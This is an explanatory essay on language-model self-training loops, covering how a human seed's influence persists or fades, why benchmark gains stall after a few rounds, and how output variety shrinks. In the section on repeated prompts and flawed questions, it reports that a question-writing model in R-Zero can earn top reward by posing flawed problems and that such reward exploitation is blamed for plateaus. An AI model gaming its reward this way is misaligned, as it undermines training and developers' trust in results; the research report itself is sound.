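Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, came close to testing this by changing the starting data. They trained a small GPT-style model, with about 10.6 million parameters, on logic expressions such as "not ( True and False )". A computer can evaluate each expression, so the content of a sample can be checked exactly. In each generation, they sampled 10,000 expressions and trained a new model from scratch on those alone, so the starting data could influence later models only through the generated expressions.

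The experiments used three kinds of starting data: only expressions that evaluate to True, only expressions that evaluate to False, and an equal mixture. Each had five runs of ten generations. When the starting data were all True, the number of true expressions fell by around 20% in the first generation and then climbed again. When they were all False, the number of true expressions rose at first and then fell until the samples contained only false expressions. In both cases, the samples moved back toward the starting data.

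Of the five mixed runs, one moved quickly to all True, one moved quickly to all False, and one drifted slowly towards True. The other two were still balanced after ten generations. Someone who saw only a finished model that produced only true expressions could not tell whether its starting data had been all True or half True and half False.

As the resampling model would lead us to expect, a one-sided start persisted and runs from an even start split in both directions, but chance sampling can't explain how fast they split. In two of the runs, the share of true expressions reached 0% or 100%. If that share starts at 50% and each generation draws 10,000 independent samples, chance typically moves it only 1.6 percentage points after ten generations.

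The most likely additional cause is the sampling temperature. Briesch and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.8, which raises each token's probability to the power 1.25 before rescaling. This is the update from the previous model with $a = 1.25$, applied to each token. It would magnify any small lead that arose by chance. Training errors could add to this effect, and they probably explain the early 20% drop, since pure resampling would have left the expected share unchanged. Most loops that train language models also sample below a temperature of 1 or select the higher-scoring outputs, so they probably combine drift with something that amplifies it.

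The model in this experiment, with ten million parameters and eight kinds of token, is very different from an assistant with a human-written seed. Still, the experiment is unusual in changing only the starting data, and it shows that within the same training loop, the starting data's influence can persist or the outcome can be close to even chance.

### Learners that return to their own leanings

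Unlike pure resampling, which does not drift in any particular direction, a pretrained model tends toward the kinds of response it already produces more readily. Psychologists worked out the consequences of such biases for chains of human learners long before anyone trained a language model on its own output.

In iterated learning, one person learns a language from examples, produces new examples, and passes only those to the next person. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, assumed that every learner has the same prior, which is the probability they give each possible language before hearing any examples. Each learner uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the examples, picks a language at random with the resulting probabilities, and speaks it. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain grows, the probability that a learner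 speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard. They explained that this happens because the prior influences every learner, while the first examples enter the chain only once.

For a language model, the prior would represent everything that makes some behaviours easier to learn than others before fine-tuning begins, which is mostly pretraining. The mathematics predicts that the seed's influence disappears and the pretrained model's tendencies replace it.

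A small chain of models shows how quickly the starting point's influence fades. Suppose each model has one of two habits. A "brief" model gives a short answer 80% of the time and a list 20% of the time, and a "list" model reverses those percentages. The prior assigns the list habit a probability of 60%. Each model learns from one answer given by the previous model.

A learner that sees a list gives the list habit a probability of $0.6\times0.8/(0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.2)$, or 86%, compared with 27% after seeing a short answer. If the previous model had the short-answer habit, the next learner therefore adopts the list habit with probability $0.2\times0.86+0.8\times0.27$, about 39%. The figure is 74% if the previous model had the list habit. One round thus narrows the gap between two loops that began with opposite habits from 100 percentage points to 35.

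Griffiths and Kalish give the general rule for two options. The gap shrinks each round by the factor

$$
\lambda_2 = 1 - q_{12} - q_{21}
$$

where $q_{12}$ is the chance that a learner taught by the second kind of model ends up as the first kind, and $q_{21}$ is the chance of the opposite mistake. In the example, with lists as the first kind, these are 0.39 and 0.26, so $\lambda_2$ is 0.35. After four rounds the gap is 1.5 points, and both loops have settled near the prior's 60%.

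That result depends on how much each learner sees. The same calculation with more answers per round gives:

| Answers seen per round | Gap left after one round | Gap left after four rounds | Rounds needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 1.5% | Less than 1 |
| 5 | 81% | 42% | About 3 |
| 20 | 99.6% | 98% | About 160 |

All three chains end in the same place, but with 20 answers per round, the seed's influence would have barely begun to fade after four rounds. Twenty answers are enough to make the previous model's habit obvious, so learners seldom mistake one habit for the other. If the two habits never overlapped, so that a brief model never wrote a list, no learner would ever confuse them and the starting habit would last forever. Griffiths and Kalish call such a state a sink.

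This suggests that different parts of the seed may fade from a loop at very different speeds. The first volunteer's preference for short answers shows up in thousands of training examples, so each new model can learn it accurately. A phrase that the volunteer used only for laundry questions might appear twice in a round, and the pretrained model's default wording would soon replace it.

Two of the theorem's conditions fit real loops badly. One is that learners pick a habit at random, in proportion to its probability. Griffiths and Kalish also studied learners who always choose the most probable option, and note that the usual way of training neural networks can be seen as a version of this. In the one-answer example, such learners end at 50% lists instead of 60%, and the gap shrinks more slowly, to 60% of its size each round. If the prior for lists were above 80%, they would all choose lists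 from the first round on, and the seed would be forgotten at once. The prior still affects the final mixture, but the mixture no longer matches it.

The other condition is that each learner starts with the same prior. This holds if developers train the original pretrained model on the latest data every round. Yuan and colleagues instead trained $M_3$ from $M_2$, and $M_2$ from $M_1$. Each model's prior therefore already included what its predecessors had learned from the seed, so the theorem doesn't predict a return to the pretrained model.

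*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied the framework to language models, and experiments with several models supported the paper's predictions. Those experiments used examples in prompts, which leave the weights unchanged. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) summarises the formal result: if a model learning from examples in its prompt behaves approximately like a Bayesian learner, repeated self-training strengthens its prior biases in every round. It is an open question whether fine-tuning also resembles the random choice in the theorem, and Guo, Wu and Yiu call the match a structural correspondence rather than a mathematical equivalence.

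Guo and colleagues ran the fine-tuning version and met the shared-prior condition. They trained LLaMA-2-7B for ten rounds, each time starting from the same pretrained model and training it on 50,000 passages from the previous round's model. One seed was ordinary text from the Pile, a large text collection, and the other was artificial text from a perfectly regular grammar. They measured how closely similarity in meaning between sentences matched similarity in structure, on a scale where human-written text scored about 0.43.

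On a measure of sentence structure, the ordinary seed scored 0.41, rose to 0.47 by round three and fell to 0.31 by round ten. The regular seed went from 0.52 to 0.54 and then to 0.33. The gap between them shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, as it would if both were converging to a shared prior. However, two models can score the same on this one measure and still differ in tone, subject matter or opinions. The seeds were also limited to passages of text, with no instructions or rankings.

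The point on which the loops converged depended on the filter as well as the pretrained model. In another version, Guo and colleagues had a larger model score each passage on whether a reader could recover its content, and they kept the best 70%. Starting from the ordinary seed, that loop finished at 0.48 after ten rounds, compared with 0.33 for a loop that kept a random 70%. This difference of 0.15 was more than seven times the difference that remained between the two seeds.

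## Why gains level off after a few rounds

Most papers on self-training loops report benchmark scores, which usually rise for a few rounds, then stay level, and sometimes fall. A stall alone is weak evidence that the human seed has run out, because scores also level off in loops that reuse their seed in every round and in loops that have hardly any seed.

### From two rounds to six

Yuan and colleagues stopped their self-rewarding loop while it was still improving, so their results don't show gains levelling off. They tested each model on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to compare each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. $M_1$, trained only on the seed, won 9.94% of the comparisons, $M_2$ won 15.38% and $M_3$ won 20.44%. Each round of training on self-generated pairs added a little over five percentage points.

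Later in 2024, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues) tested a similar loop, DICE, which got worse in its third round. DICE needs no written judging instructions. It scores each response by how much more probable the latest round of training has made it, which is $s(x,y)$ in the DPO formula. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the ones with the highest and lowest length-corrected scores form a preference pair.

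DICE started from two models already trained with DPO on an existing preference dataset. For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran a loop in which each model gave marks out of five. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which are statistically corrected for answer length.

| Round | DICE, Zephyr 7B | DICE, Llama 3 8B | Marks out of five, Zephyr 7B | Marks out of five, Llama 3 8B |
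|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.7% | 18.2% | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 25.1% | 15.4% | 20.3% |
| 2 | 20.7% | 27.6% | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 20.6% | 14.0% | 16.9% |

DICE lost most of its gains in one round, even though it mixes some of the original preference pairs into each round's data. Chen and colleagues suspect that using the same prompts every time contributed, but they did not test this. The score DICE uses could be another cause. In round one it reflects what the model learned from the original preferences, but in round three it reflects only what changed in round two, including any mistakes. This can't be the whole explanation, since performance also fell in the loop that uses marks out of five instead.

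In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran SPIN for five rounds on 50,000 responses from UltraChat200k, starting from Mistral-7B. The average score on ten benchmarks began at 48.4%, peaked at 49.3% in round three and ended at 48.6%. About three quarters of the decline after round three came from one school mathematics test, on which SPIN's score had swung between 33% and 40%, so the evidence of a real decline is weak. Their own method, SPACE, uses the same responses with a different loss. It improved in every round and reached 52.4%, although three quarters of the gain came in the first two rounds.

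Gains from a related method, SPIF, levelled off more clearly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, ran SPIF for six rounds on Qwen3-4B. The model's average score on four benchmarks rose by 2.4 points in the first round, 0.7 in the second and 0.4 in the third, then stayed roughly level. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) had found that gains levelled off after four or five rounds.

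### Fifteen rounds

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six loops for 15 rounds each. All six started from the pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base and were tested on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

| Loop | Best round | Accuracy in best round | Accuracy in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, a loop with no selection of questions or shaping of rewards | 4 | 43.0% | 28.9% |
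| STaR, which trains on the model's own worked solutions that reach the right answer | 9 | 45.4% | 36.4% |
| SPIN | 7 | 47.6% | 37.4% |
| Absolute Zero | 9 | 48.3% | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 9 | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 8 | 49.9% | 45.5% |

Wang and colleagues studied the first loop most closely. Its accuracy was 41.6% in round two, 42.3% in round three and 43.0% in round four. They date the decline from round nine, but accuracy had already dropped to 38.3% by round eight. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts also fell, from 75.4% in round four to 55.6% in round 15, so the later models were failing on problems that the earlier ones could solve with a few tries. The average number of different correct solutions per problem in eight attempts fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

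The paper first introduces this run as R-Zero, but later calls it Vanilla and lists R-Zero separately. The distinction matters because the separately listed R-Zero kept improving until round nine. According to an appendix, the Vanilla loop checked answers against the true ones. This would bring outside information into every round, but questions a model invents do not normally come with true answers.

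The scores are useful mainly for comparing rounds. In the paper's main comparison, the same pretrained model scores 68% on MATH before any self-training, well above every figure in the table. The 15-round tests must therefore have used stricter marking or different problems.

### Measuring what a round adds

Wang and colleagues wanted a warning sign that appears before accuracy falls. They define the learnable information gain of a round as how much harder its text is to predict than the previous round's, for a small model that has just learned the previous round's text:

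$$
C_t = \bar{\ell}_{t-1}(\mathcal{D}_t) - \bar{\ell}_{t-1}(\mathcal{D}_{t-1})
$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the set of questions and answers from round $t$. The small model is Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters. In each round, Wang and colleagues train a fresh copy for one pass over $\mathcal{D}_{t-1}$. $\bar{\ell}_{t-1}$ is the average of −ln *p* per token, where *p* is the probability this copy assigns to the actual next token. If the average is 1.20 on the old text and 1.35 on the new text, the gain is 0.15. If the two rounds contain the same mixture of text, the gain is zero however poorly the small model has learned it, because its errors cancel.

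In the Vanilla loop, the gain reached zero in round three, one round before accuracy peaked, and then stayed near zero. Across the six loops, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before the peak. The drop also came one round before the peak when Wang and colleagues switched to Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy peaked in round five, and to programming tasks, where it peaked in round six. Matching the lengths of the texts and standardising their format did not change when the drop came, so longer answers alone don't explain it.

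Stopping each loop after two consecutive rounds below that threshold gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% at round 15. Stopping when accuracy on held-out problems no longer improved gave 47.0%. The gain is therefore most useful for deciding when to stop if a developer has no reliable test, as with open-ended advice.

However, a gain of zero doesn't mean that the model has stopped changing. If the small model matched the previous round perfectly, the gain would be

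$$
C_t = \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1})
$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of text in round $t$, KL measures how far that distribution has moved from the previous one, and $H$, the entropy, measures its variety. A loss of variety can cancel out a large movement. Suppose half of the answers in one round are lists and half are short paragraphs, and in the next round 90% are lists. Treating each answer as a single unit, the KL term is 0.37 and the entropy falls by 0.37, so the gain is exactly zero. A loop could abandon a terse volunteer's style while this measure showed nothing new.

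Data can be novel without being useful. A batch of nonsense, for example, would be hard to predict and would have a high gain. Wang and colleagues recognise part of this problem, and when they choose extra training data they also check whether it resembles questions the model gets wrong.

### Preference pairs that become alike

The learning signal can also fade inside each preference pair. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training changes the weights, is

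$$
-\beta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat r)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr], \qquad \hat r = s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)
$$

The factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ is large when the model hasn't yet learned to separate the two responses. The term in square brackets is the change that would make the winner more probable minus the change that would make the loser more probable.

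In the squeaky-hinge example, the winner recommended oil and the loser recommended sandpaper, so the two changes were very different. Several rounds later, both responses might be seven-step lists about oil that differ only in their last line. Every token before the first difference adds the same amount to both terms and cancels out, so the model learns little more from the pair than which closing line to use.

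*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this convergence in a self-rewarding loop on Llama 3.1 8B. Over four rounds, the model's internal representations of the better and worse responses became more similar, and the difference between their quality scores, as judged by GPT-4o mini, shrank by a factor of nine. The paper also proves that the length of the bracketed term in the gradient is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations. The constant can differ from pair to pair, so the gradient is guaranteed to vanish as the representations converge only if the constants stay bounded.

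The loop's scores did not collapse, although the result has been described as a collapse of training. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.7% to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9%. Its score on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, peaked in round three and then slipped from 9.4% to 8.8%, well within the margin of error. The loop had new prompts in each round, which may have helped.

One remedy is to keep the losing response in each training pair bad. The model trained only on the seed data also answers each prompt, and its lowest-scoring response becomes the loser if it scores below the current model's worst. With this change alone, the win rate after four rounds was 25.7% instead of 19.9%. The full method also takes better winners from a temporary model trained one step ahead. It reached 27.9% in two rounds, each of which ran DPO twice.

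Training reused the responses closest to the seed as examples of what to avoid. The model's benchmark performance improved as it learned to move away from its earlier, seed-trained version, so progress is not necessarily a sign of the seed's influence.

### Errors that the judge misses

A loop that filters its own answers can improve only if its judge can tell which ones are better. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the available improvement the generation-verification gap:

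$$
\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\bigl(f[w(\hat u_g)]\bigr) - J(f)
$$

Here $f$ is the model that writes the answers, $g$ is the judge, and $J$ is the true average quality of a set of answers. The judge gives each answer a score $\hat u_g$, and $w$ turns that score into a weight, such as 1 to keep the answer and 0 to discard it. The gap is the average quality of the answers after filtering minus their average quality before it. If the next model learns to reproduce the filtered answers accurately, it improves by roughly this amount.

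Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, 20% contain errors that it can detect and 20% contain errors that it can't. If it discards the answers with detectable errors, 60 of every 80 remaining answers are right, or 75%. The gap in accuracy between the filtered and unfiltered answers is 15 points. If the next model learns the filtered mixture perfectly, it will have nothing left to discard, so the gap will close even though a quarter of its answers are still wrong.

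Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of pretrained models, with 128 answers to each question. When the models repeatedly trained on their own output, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, at a rate that did not depend on the model's capacity. Some small models had no positive gap under nearly every method of judging, so they were unlikely to improve even once. The gap was larger when a stronger model judged a weaker one's answers.

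Other evidence suggests that the judge helps cause the leveling off. In the self-rewarding experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own scores with those of an outside judge. A judge with 13 billion parameters gave clearly better results, while one with 6 billion did about as well as self-judging.

The models in Song and colleagues' main experiments were not fine-tuned on a human seed, although each prompt included four worked examples. So the gap can close even when there is no seed to run out. But in Yuan and colleagues' loop, the seed helped teach the model how to judge. A better set of judging examples might help the model find more errors and delay the stall. That would be a lasting effect of the seed, even if its style didn't show in the answers.

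### A fixed target

As with SPIN, a model trained with SPIF has nothing left to imitate once it matches its fixed set of responses. Li and colleagues show that under SPIN's exact update, the distance to the target, measured by KL divergence, shrinks each round to at most $1 - 1/\beta$ of its previous value, where $\beta$ is the parameter $\lambda$ in the earlier SPIN formula. If $\beta$ is 2, the distance is at most 50% of the original after one round, 25% after two and 12.5% after three. Most of the progress would come early, as it did in the SPIF experiments.

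However, the proof requires $\beta$ to be at least 1, and the SPIF experiments set it to 0.001. With $\beta$ below 0.5, SPIN's exact update would overshoot the target and land further away on the other side. If there are two possible answers, for example, each round multiplies the difference between the model's log-odds and the target's by $1 - 1/\beta$, which is −3 when $\beta$ is 0.25. In practice, small learning rates and short training runs prevent such jumps. The theorem therefore supports the idea of a limit but doesn't explain why SPIF levelled off after the third round.

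A model that reached this limit would be influenced by the seed as strongly as possible. Its scores would stop rising because it had learned the target responses completely. In these experiments, the targets were UltraChat's machine-written responses, so a model at the limit would match machine writing rather than human writing.

There is also good evidence that SPIN stalls before it reaches the limit. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with SPIN, SPACE and SPIF for three rounds on 50,000 UltraChat examples. On the same four benchmarks, SPIN averaged 64.8%, SPACE 65.7% and SPIF 66.7%. All three methods used the same target responses, so a lack of useful material in them can't explain why SPIN finished last.

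Wang and colleagues trace SPIN's problem to its loss, which depends only on the difference between the scores of the target response and the model's response. If the two responses are identical, the difference is zero whatever the weights are. The loss is then flat and gives no reason to prefer one model over another, including the good one that training has just produced. SPACE scores each response separately. With equal numbers of target and generated responses, its loss for a pair is

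$$
-\ln\sigma\bigl(r(y)\bigr) - \ln\sigma\bigl(-r(y')\bigr)
$$

where $y$ is the target response, $y'$ is the model's own, and $r$ is the log of how much more probable the new model makes a response than the old one did. If $y$ and $y'$ are identical, this loss is lowest when $r$ is zero, so training has a reason to leave the model as it is.

SPIN can also make a model less likely to write the target responses, even though every training pair includes one from the seed data. Its loss can fall while both responses in a pair become less probable, as long as the probability of the model's own response falls faster. Wang and colleagues saw this in the first round, when the model became better at separating the target responses from its own but less likely to write them. Under SPACE, the target responses became more probable.

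### Repeated prompts and flawed questions

Refreshing the answers mattered more than changing the prompts. When Wang and colleagues trained for extra passes on the first round's pairs, scores levelled off below those of a second round with the same prompts and newly generated answers. The suspicion in DICE that repeated prompts limit gains is plausible, because a model has less to learn from an instruction it already answers well. But SPACE used the same 50,000 prompts for five rounds and improved in all of them.

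Reusing old labels is riskier because a mistake can enter training repeatedly. Yu and colleagues ran a self-training loop that reuses answers it has already selected as correct. The average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.1% to 40.3% in three rounds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 45.3% to 50.6% for one with 7 billion. Further rounds raised scores only slightly or lowered them, which they attribute to accumulated errors in the labels.

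When a model writes its own questions, it can also learn to earn rewards without writing useful ones. In R-Zero, a well-chosen hard problem can earn the Challenger the top reward by splitting the Solver's attempts between different answers, but so can a problem that leaves out a necessary number. The Solver then trains on a meaningless label for the flawed problem. Wang and colleagues report that Bailey and colleagues (2026) attribute the plateau in long self-play runs to a question-writer that exploits its reward in this general way. They also cite Pu and colleagues (2026), who found that the filter used to select training tasks mattered more for stability than the design of the reward.

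### A spent seed or a spent signal

Of these causes, only the fixed target requires a seed, though a seed can also affect how well the judge finds errors. In the 15-round comparison, SPIN, which has reference answers in every round, peaked in round seven, while Absolute Zero, which starts with almost no human data, peaked in round nine. Absolute Zero should have peaked first if gains usually level off because the seed is used up.

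The loops that improved for longer had advantages other than a larger seed. R-Zero peaked five rounds later than the Vanilla loop, and the most likely reasons are its filter and its penalty for repetition. SPACE's loss remained informative, and the judge in Chu and colleagues' loop kept learning. Human examples can also help. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, human anchor data delayed the plateau.

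In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang and colleagues offer a more general argument that a closed loop must run out. If $P_t$ stands for the model's parameters in round $t$ and $X$ for the ability that the loop is meant to acquire, then

$$
I(P_{t+1};X) \le I(P_t;X)
$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Generating text and training on it can't add information about $X$ unless some comes from outside. But this inequality also holds during the early rounds, when accuracy is rising, because a model can get better at using information that it already has. It therefore can't predict when the gains will stop.

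The same inequality applies if $X$ is the choice of seed. Once a loop stops using the seed, no later model can contain more information about which seed it came from than the first model did. This is consistent with the earlier example, where the gap grew from four points to 92, because the difference between the seeds was already in the first models' weights and later rounds only made it more visible in the answers.

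An experiment could test whether gains level off because the human seed data is exhausted or because the prompts and judge no longer provide a useful training signal. It would use three copies of a stalled model and change one thing in each. The first would get new prompts but no new human answers, the second would get a stronger judge, and the third would get new human answers to the old prompts. If either of the first two started improving again, the original seed data would not have been the obstacle. If only the third improved, the original human examples had probably become the limit. The third copy would keep the old prompts because human examples on new subjects would also add new prompts.

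Wang and colleagues ran a test close to the first of these. After their version of the loop had stopped, they gave the model mathematics questions from outside collections, discarded the accompanying solutions and had it write its own. Its average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.6% to 55.7%, so new questions were enough to restart progress without new human answers.

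## How the variety of outputs shrinks

New questions can restart a stalled loop, but many loops generate their own questions, which tend to become more alike over successive rounds. The answers to any one question also tend to become more alike. Either can happen without the other. For example, a model might generate questions about hinges, tax returns and sourdough but answer them all with seven-step lists, or it might vary its answers but generate questions only about doors. Answer variety can shrink in any loop, but question variety can shrink only in loops that generate new questions.

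A human seed supplies both subjects and ways of answering, so either loss could erase part of it. But a narrower model isn't always further from its seed. If the loop produced only the terse volunteer's two-sentence answer, it would have lost nearly all its variety but kept the seed's style.

### Four measures

The distinct n-gram score measures variety in wording. An n-gram is a run of *n* words, and the score is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. The answers "oil the hinge pin" and "oil the door hinge" contain eight words, five of them different, so the score for single words is 5/8, or 0.63. For pairs of words it is 5/6, or 0.83. Researchers often average the scores for runs of one to five words.

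Embedding distance measures variety in meaning. A model such as Sentence-BERT turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and answers with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 if two embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. Suppose two answers that recommend oil have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to an answer that recommends a carpenter. The average similarity is 0.5, so the score is also 0.5. Without the carpenter answer, the score would be 0.1.

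The distinct-equations score measures variety in mathematical working by dividing the number of different equations by the total number. Suppose a problem asks for the cost of three hinges at $4 each and a $2 tin of oil. One solution contains 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 + 2 = 14, and another contains 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 and 12 + 2 = 14. One equation appears twice, so there are three different equations out of four, and the score is 0.75.

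Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of *k* answers is correct. If a model answers question $x$ correctly with probability $p_x$, and there are $Q$ questions, its expected value is

$$
\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{x}\bigl[1-(1-p_x)^k\bigr]
$$

Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first problem and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with four attempts per problem the first model reaches 94% and the other stays at 50%. Pass@k can therefore reveal a loss that doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy. But it measures variety only indirectly, since a model that repeats one correct solution word for word scores 100%.

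### More accurate and less varied

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) was an early controlled study of answer variety. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on a benchmark's training problems and reference solutions to produce $M_1$. In each later round, the current model wrote 50 answers to every training problem, and they sorted the answers by whether the final result matched the reference. They compared three training methods: using the correct answers as demonstrations, running DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and alternating between the two.

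Accuracy generally rose before it levelled off. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written by people, Mistral-7B went from 61.8% to a best score of 68.9% with demonstrations, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with the alternating method. Meanwhile, its answers, both right and wrong, became less varied in wording, meaning and equations under all three methods. DPO preserved slightly more variety in meaning than demonstrations did. The much larger Llama 2 70B also lost variety.

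Most of the loss of variety is probably real, though part of the fall among correct answers may come from the measures themselves. About 63% of $M_1$'s sampled answers to GSM8K problems were correct. As accuracy rises, the set of correct answers grows, and a larger set repeats more words and equations even if the model's way of answering hasn't changed. But the set of wrong answers shrinks, which should raise its scores, and those fell too. Embedding distance is an average over pairs, so adding more answers doesn't by itself lower it.

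Wu and colleagues also looked at the problems that $M_1$ got wrong but later models got right, judging each model by a single answer produced without random sampling. $M_1$ solved nearly all of these problems when allowed up to 64 sampled answers for each. The later rounds had mostly made the model better at choosing answers it could already produce. This evidence is weak for CommonsenseQA, one of the four benchmarks, because each question has five options and 64 random guesses would almost always include the right one. It is stronger for GSM8K, although a model can sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning.

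$M_1$ had already learned from the human solutions, so most of what the later models could do was in place after pretraining and training on the seed. The experiment can't show how much each contributed, because it included no $M_1$ trained on a different seed.

Wu and colleagues suggest that less varied solutions may leave a model worse at unfamiliar problems. Mistral-7B became worse at harder algebra problems from the MATH benchmark when trained on GSM8K with the two methods that used demonstrations. With DPO, it improved overall, but the gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened. Llama 2 70B improved on MATH despite losing variety, so less varied answers don't always harm performance elsewhere.

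### Errors in selection

A model can also lose the ability to solve some problems. When Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers over several rounds, pass@k rose for small values of *k* and fell for large ones. The models became more reliable on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given many attempts.

To find out why, Song and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with Qwen-1.5 7B and changed only the judge. Pass@k did not degrade with correct labels, but it fell as before when the judge was Qwen-1.5 72B, a much stronger model that still makes mistakes. An imperfect judge accepts some wrong answers, and on certain questions the next model can converge on one of them. Correct labels prevent this by removing every wrong answer.

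Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 90%. The judge accepts the correct answer half the time, perhaps because the working looks unusual, and the familiar wrong answer 80% of the time. If each new model reproduces the accepted answers exactly, the correct share falls to 6.5%, 4.2% and 2.6% over three rounds. The chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts drops from 97% to 58%. On other questions, where the judge prefers the correct answer, the model improves, so average accuracy can still rise. If correct labels were used instead of the judge to select answers, the correct share on the first question would rise from 10% to 100% in one round.

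The comparison suggests that selection errors are the cause, because the model trained on its own output in both cases. But it covers only one 7-billion-parameter model on one benchmark, and correct labels add outside information that most self-training loops don't have.

Correct labels also don't preserve every kind of variety. Wu and colleagues used them in every round, and the outputs still became less varied in wording, meaning and equations. Labels can keep a correct answer from disappearing, but they don't require the model to keep several ways of reaching it. As in the resampling model, a rare solution method can disappear by chance even if no judge rejects it.

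The finding may not carry over to open-ended writing, where there is often no single correct answer for a judge to miss. Suppose half of a model's answers about a squeaky hinge are short paragraphs and half are lists, all of them accurate, and users slightly prefer lists. A judge that ranked the answers exactly as users would make no selection errors, but it could still eliminate the paragraphs. If the loop keeps the best of four answers, a paragraph wins only when all four are paragraphs, so 94% of the winners are lists even though users prefer lists only slightly.

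One could apply pass@k to style by counting answers written like the seed instead of correct answers. If only 5% of a model's answers were still as brief as the volunteer's, 50 attempts would include at least one such answer 92% of the time. A style can therefore seem to have disappeared when the model has only become less likely to use it.

### Choosing varied answers

A loop can slow the loss of variety by changing which answers it trains on. In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reference solutions, then ran up to six rounds of preference training with correct labels. Their method keeps answers from all previous rounds, removes those whose embeddings are extreme outliers, and builds the training set by repeatedly adding the answer that most increases its variety.

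The table compares this method with the plain loop when the model writes 50 answers per question in each round.

| Measure | GSM8K, plain loop | GSM8K, DIVE | MATH, plain loop | MATH, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams in correct answers | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Embedding distance in correct answers | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| Pass@1 | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
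| Pass@50 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

On GSM8K, variety in wording rose by 45%, with almost no change in the share of problems solved in one attempt or in 50. On MATH, the answers became more varied, but the model solved slightly fewer problems within 50 attempts. More varied answers therefore don't guarantee that a model can solve more problems. The figures come from each method's best round, so they may compare models at different stages.

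Retaining old answers increased variety only slightly by itself. On GSM8K, it raised the distinct n-gram score from 0.309 to 0.348, while choosing varied answers from only the current round raised it to 0.440. The old answers include some from the first fine-tuned model, so in this experiment, using answers closer to the seed data helped variety less than selecting for it did.

### Questions that only look new

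R-Zero penalizes repetition only among questions in the same batch, and *R-Diverse* describes two ways this penalty can fail. The Challenger, which writes the questions, has no record of earlier rounds, so it can return to a type of question that earned high rewards before. A batch may also contain the same exercise in different words, because the penalty compares sequences of words.

Suppose one question describes chickens and rabbits with 10 heads and 28 legs, and another describes motorcycles and cars with 10 vehicles and 28 wheels. The questions share few words, but both reduce to $x+y=10$ and $2x+4y=28$, and the answer to both is six and four. A model that has solved the first learns little from the second. Length can also hide repetition, because longer questions can look more varied, and R-Zero's questions grow longer.

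The remedy in *R-Diverse* is to compare the methods needed to solve the questions. A coding model turns each question into a short program with generic variable names, so the rabbits and cars produce nearly the same code. A second model converts the program into an embedding, and the loop stores the embeddings from every round. The Challenger then pays a penalty for resembling its past work:

$$
P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[m-0.5]_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[a-0.25]_+
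$$

Here $m$ is the new question's similarity to the closest stored question, $a$ is its average similarity to all stored questions, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. If $m$ is 0.9 and $a$ is 0.35, the penalty is 0.25. The first term penalizes near-copies, and the second penalizes questions in areas the loop has already covered heavily.

To measure repetition, the study used GPT-4o to check whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three closest earlier questions. Over five rounds, the share of repeats in R-Zero rose from 71% to 84%, even as its own penalty for repetition went down. With the new penalty, the share fell from 59% to 53%. Each round adds more old questions to match, so some increase would be expected even if the Challenger's habits stayed the same. The fall is therefore stronger evidence than the rise that those habits changed. However, more than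 half of the questions repeated earlier ones even with a penalty designed to prevent it.

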